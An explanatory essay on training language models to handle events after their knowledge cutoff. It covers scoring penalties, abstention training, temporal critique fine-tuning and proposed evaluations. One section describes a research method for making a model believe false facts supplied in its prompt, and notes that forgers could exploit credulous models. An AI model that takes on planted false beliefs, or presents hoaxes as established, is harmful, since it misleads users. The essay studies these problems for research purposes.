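A penalty for mistakes changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

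$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with $k = 3$ and 90% with $k = 9$. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) OpenAI's stated preferences don't determine which $k$ to use. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI prefers a correct answer to no answer and no answer to a wrong one, but any $k$ above zero gives that ranking.

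Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that the same model can guess in an exam and decline to answer where mistakes have serious consequences. They call this an open rubric. When they scored GPT-5-mini and o4-mini this way, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

One experiment shows how judging models by accuracy alone discourages caution. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and the system abstained if the two answers disagreed. This simple safeguard cut errors for every model but also lost some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

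That safeguard works better for invented details than for denials. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, which a comparison would catch. A model that denies an event because its training data lacks it may well deny it every time, so the two replies would agree. Any method that detects errors by their inconsistency would miss such repeated denials. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing.

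Confident errors are still avoidable. A model can always abstain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, but teaching it when to abstain is difficult.

### The mix of true and invented claims

Whether penalizing mistakes stops a model from denying recent events depends on how many of the unfamiliar claims in its training are false. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose training includes many claims that the model can't recognize, and a share $f$ of them are invented. If the model calls them all false, it earns an average of

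$$f - k(1-f)$$

| Share invented | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

In the middle column, if 80% of the unfamiliar claims are invented, always answering "false" earns an average of 0.2 points per claim, more than the zero for abstaining. Training will then reinforce denial despite the penalty. If only half are invented, always answering "false" loses an average of one point per claim, so the model does better to abstain.

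The table also gives the scores of a credulous model that always answers "true", if its shares are read as shares of *true* claims. With $k = 3$, neither always answering "true" nor always answering "false" gives a positive average score as long as between 25% and 75% of the unfamiliar claims are invented. Raising the penalty widens this range, but it also makes the model abstain on questions where it is 85% sure.

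A lopsided mix could easily arise by accident. A developer who wants a model to catch false premises might have someone invent events, products and people. The true claims used for comparison usually come from existing documents, many of which the model saw in pretraining. Almost every claim the model doesn't recognize is then false, so it can score well by treating unfamiliar claims as false. Developers rarely publish their training mixes, so this is a guess about how denials might arise.

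A model that calls every unfamiliar claim false would do badly once people used it. If 80% of the unfamiliar claims users bring are true, it would lose an average of 2.2 points per claim at the same penalty.

Real claims also contain clues, so a good model wouldn't give them all the same answer. It should still reject a claim that a queen opened Parliament after her death. A balanced mix of true and false claims removes the reward for treating novelty itself as a clue, but still rewards the model for using what it knows.

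Another option is to grade whether the model had grounds for its answer, as Thakur and colleagues do in their Minecraft tests. Answering "false" then loses points on every claim the model could not check, whatever the mix of true and false claims in the test. The grader needs to know what the model could have learned, which is easy to determine for an event dated well after the cutoff but not for an obscure event from 2015.

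### Training a model to abstain

Researchers usually teach abstention by finding out what a model doesn't know and training it to say so. R-Tuning, from 2024, is an early example:

1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.
3. Fine-tune it to express certainty about its answers to the former and uncertainty about the latter.

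Newer work often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward sets the confidence threshold for answering, just as the penalty does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a reward of 0.75 for abstaining makes answering the better choice only when the model is more than 75% confident.

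Both approaches depend on good labels. Automatic graders often look for an exact match with a list of accepted answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* warns that the list may omit a valid answer. A model trained on labels that mark correct answers wrong would learn to disclaim things it knows.

These methods mostly use facts from well before the cutoff, so their value here depends on whether the habit carries over to recent events. Results from the 14 models that Şenol and colleagues tested hint that it might. Scores on obscure facts and scores on recent events had a correlation of 0.82, while neither was clearly related to how well a model noticed that a value was missing from a document in its prompt. But these correlations compare finished models and don't show the effect of training, so a model trained on obscure facts could still deny that recent events happened.

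Practice in abstaining on one form of question might not help with another, because "Who won the election?" and "Did the president resign?" call for different kinds of abstention. Later training can also weaken the habit. In one model, 100 steps of training with a search tool cut the abstention rate from 47% to 14% or less.

### Training a model to check dates

Ding and colleagues trained models to judge whether an answer fits a given date. They were addressing "leakage", the reverse of denial, in which an answer includes facts from after that date. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 should not mention that Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Preventing leakage is useful for testing investment strategies on past data.

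Their method, temporal critique fine-tuning, works like this:

1. Take a question, a cutoff date and a candidate answer.
2. Have a stronger model, such as GPT-5.4, explain whether the answer uses anything from after the date, and give a verdict.
3. Train a smaller model to produce that explanation and verdict.
4. Afterward, ask the smaller model questions in the ordinary way, without requesting a critique.

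Each question about an event appeared in 12 versions, which varied the stated cutoff (1, 14 or 30 days before the event), its phrasing (one of two) and its position (before or after the question). The table gives the results for one of the two trained models, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

| Model | Leakage on short questions | Leakage in encyclopedia-style text | Accuracy of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
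| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on correct answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 13.3% | 81.4% |

Training on critiques worked much better than training on correct answers. The larger Qwen2.5-14B also improved, with leakage on the short questions falling from 69.8% to 5.8%. A critique that checked only whether statements were true did not help, leaving leakage in the longer texts at 22.0%. The models evidently needed training in comparing facts with dates.

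The 0.8% leakage rate is less impressive than it looks, because a short answer counts as leakage only if it gives the true later outcome. Refusals and wrong guesses both count as successes. All of these events also fell after the stated cutoff, so the figure can't show whether the model still answers firmly about earlier events. The longer texts are better evidence, because their accuracy rose while leakage fell.

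The same training might also teach a model not to deny events after its real cutoff. The candidate answer would be "that didn't happen", and the critique would explain that the model can't know this because the event is dated after its cutoff. Ding and colleagues did not test this, and it would need care because their models learned to treat facts dated after a stated cutoff as off limits. A cutoff stated in a chatbot's prompt only limits what the model remembers, so a model that treated it the same way could reject a genuine article because of its date.

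### Training a model to accept supplied facts

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training that makes a model accept facts it never learned. The aim was to help safety researchers, who sometimes need to see how a model behaves when it believes something false about its situation. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They had a language model write about 10,000 false facts, some of which were dated after the cutoff.
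2. For each fact they used, models wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true.
3. They trained Qwen3-8B to write such a document when the prompt contained the matching fact in a special tag.
4. They mixed in true facts, along with ordinary requests that had no fact or an irrelevant one in the tag.
5. They put new false facts in the tag and asked questions that depended on them.

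On simple questions, the model used a new fact without mentioning where it came from 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The rates were lower on facts from two public datasets.

The method worked least well for facts dated after the cutoff, because the model tended to attribute them to its prompt. The researchers counted this as a failure, but a reply that names its source, such as "According to the article you pasted", would be better for someone asking a chatbot about the news. The largest model they trained, with 27 billion weights, used simple facts roughly 90% of the time but left out their source in at most 20% of replies, which is closer to what a chatbot should do.

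Training can evidently overcome a model's reluctance to accept recent claims, but the successes of this version show the credulity that a chatbot should avoid. One false claim was that geologists had announced in February 2026 that part of the Antarctic ice sheet had thickened by 47 meters. A trained model presented this as established and named a research leader. In another case, a model described the true account as outdated information. The researchers recommend this training as a research tool, but not for deployed models.

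A developer could instead reward a model for using well-supported reports, naming their sources and remaining doubtful about poorly supported ones. This approach is plausible, but the study did not test it. Its training facts were mostly false, and the model never had to decide which ones to believe.

### Real events the model has never seen

Balanced training requires true claims that the model can't recognize, and these are hard to find in text that it has already learned from. One way to get them is to withhold the newest documents from pretraining. A developer with text up to the end of April could stop at the end of January and use the remaining three months like this:

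1. Extract true claims from the withheld reports.
2. Make false versions by changing a detail, such as a place or a name, so that true and false claims read alike.
3. Put today's date and the real cutoff in the prompt, and train the model to abstain when it has only the claim.
4. Add reports of varying quality to some of the examples, and train the model to adjust its belief to match.
5. Include claims about well-covered earlier events, so that it keeps answering those with a firm "yes" or "no".

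The false claims should match the true ones in style. If journalists wrote all the true claims and a language model wrote all the false ones, the trained model could learn to recognize the writing style. Negating true claims to make false ones has a similar flaw, because "did not" becomes a clue that a claim is false. The developer should also train only on the replies and not on the claims, as the study of supplied facts did with its tags, so that the model doesn't memorize the events it is supposed to be ignorant of.

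Withholding the documents leaves the model without three months of knowledge. Training on them afterward would restore that knowledge, but would also make many of the learned abstentions wrong, since the model would then know about those events. Developers can avoid this loss by using events that happen between the cutoff and release instead. That gap is typically about four months, which is long enough to provide thousands of suitable events.

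The case for training on withheld documents assumes that a model will deny more real events if a larger share of the unfamiliar claims in its training are invented. Neither temporal critique training nor training on supplied facts tests this assumption. As a small first experiment, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same number of unfamiliar claims, with half of the claims invented for one copy and 80% for the other. If the assumption is right, the second copy should deny more real events. Models trained only on historical text, such as the one that stops in 1913, would suit this experiment well because all later events could supply true claims that are unfamiliar to them.

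### Side effects, and a model that ages

Cautious models withhold some useful answers. Scoring replies only as right, wrong or "I don't know" gives no credit for the best reply to many questions about the present. Suppose a chief executive on record is 72% likely to be still in office. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the threshold for answering is 75%, so the model should abstain. A user would rather hear who held the job at the last report and that this may have changed. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are incomplete and that a model can express doubt by hedging or leaving out details. A scoring rule for recent events should give such replies separate credit.

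Training a model not to deny recent events can also make it more likely to accept hoaxes. Phi-3-mini's confidence labels raised its acceptance of both true and false news, so a test that measured only denials would have shown a large improvement. Forgers could exploit this by dating their stories after the model's cutoff.

Some problems appear only after release. The chief executive in the example has a 20% chance of leaving each year, so the probability that the old answer is still correct stays above the 75% threshold for about 15 months after the last reliable record. After that, the model should stop giving the old answer without qualification. Its weights don't change at that point, so it can adjust its answer only if the prompt includes the date and training has taught it to use the date.

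The training examples may also cover too short a period, because the events between a model's cutoff and its release fall within a few months of each other. A model could learn to say "I don't know" about the summer of 2026 and still treat a date in 2028 as fictional. Developers can't collect real events from 2028 yet, but they can try the training on a model with an older cutoff, for which several years of later news already exist. They could also vary the date in the prompt, though a date alone may have little effect.

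### An evaluation that would show success

A single score can hide any of these side effects. A useful test would contain several kinds of item, chosen so that no blanket habit does well on all of them:

| Test item | Good result | Habit that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented major event from years before the cutoff | "No" | Always abstaining |
| Real event after the cutoff, no evidence | "I don't know" | Denying the unfamiliar |
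| Invented event after the cutoff, no evidence | "I don't know", unless known facts rule it out | Believing recent claims |
| Real event after the cutoff, with good reports | Accepts it and names the reports | Calling new evidence fake |
| Invented event after the cutoff, with a poor report | Stays doubtful | Believing any supplied text |

The items should come in matched sets of similar events, and the main result should be the share of sets in which a model answers every item correctly. The questions should also vary in how surprising the event is and whether the wording assumes it happened, since both may make a model more likely to deny the event.

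Şenol and colleagues' benchmark already has some of these parts, including questions about both invented things and real recent events. It also has the right kind of control for its questions about documents with a missing value, because the researchers put the value back and asked again. In 95.8% of 3,624 pairs, models declined to answer without the value and answered correctly with it, so their caution there wasn't a general refusal to answer. The questions about recent events have no such control, but asking each one again with a genuine report in the prompt would supply it.

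Denial also needs its own label, which that benchmark lacks, and people should check the labels. When Şenol and colleagues validated their method, two people sorting replies into four categories agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the study's sorting program reached only 0.41 against the human labels. Its errors also differed between Claude models and the rest, which could distort a comparison between companies.

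Finally, researchers would need to repeat the test every few months after release, with fresh events and the correct date, for as long as people use the model. The events must also be newer than those used in the humility training, or a model could pass by having learned which months to be humble about.
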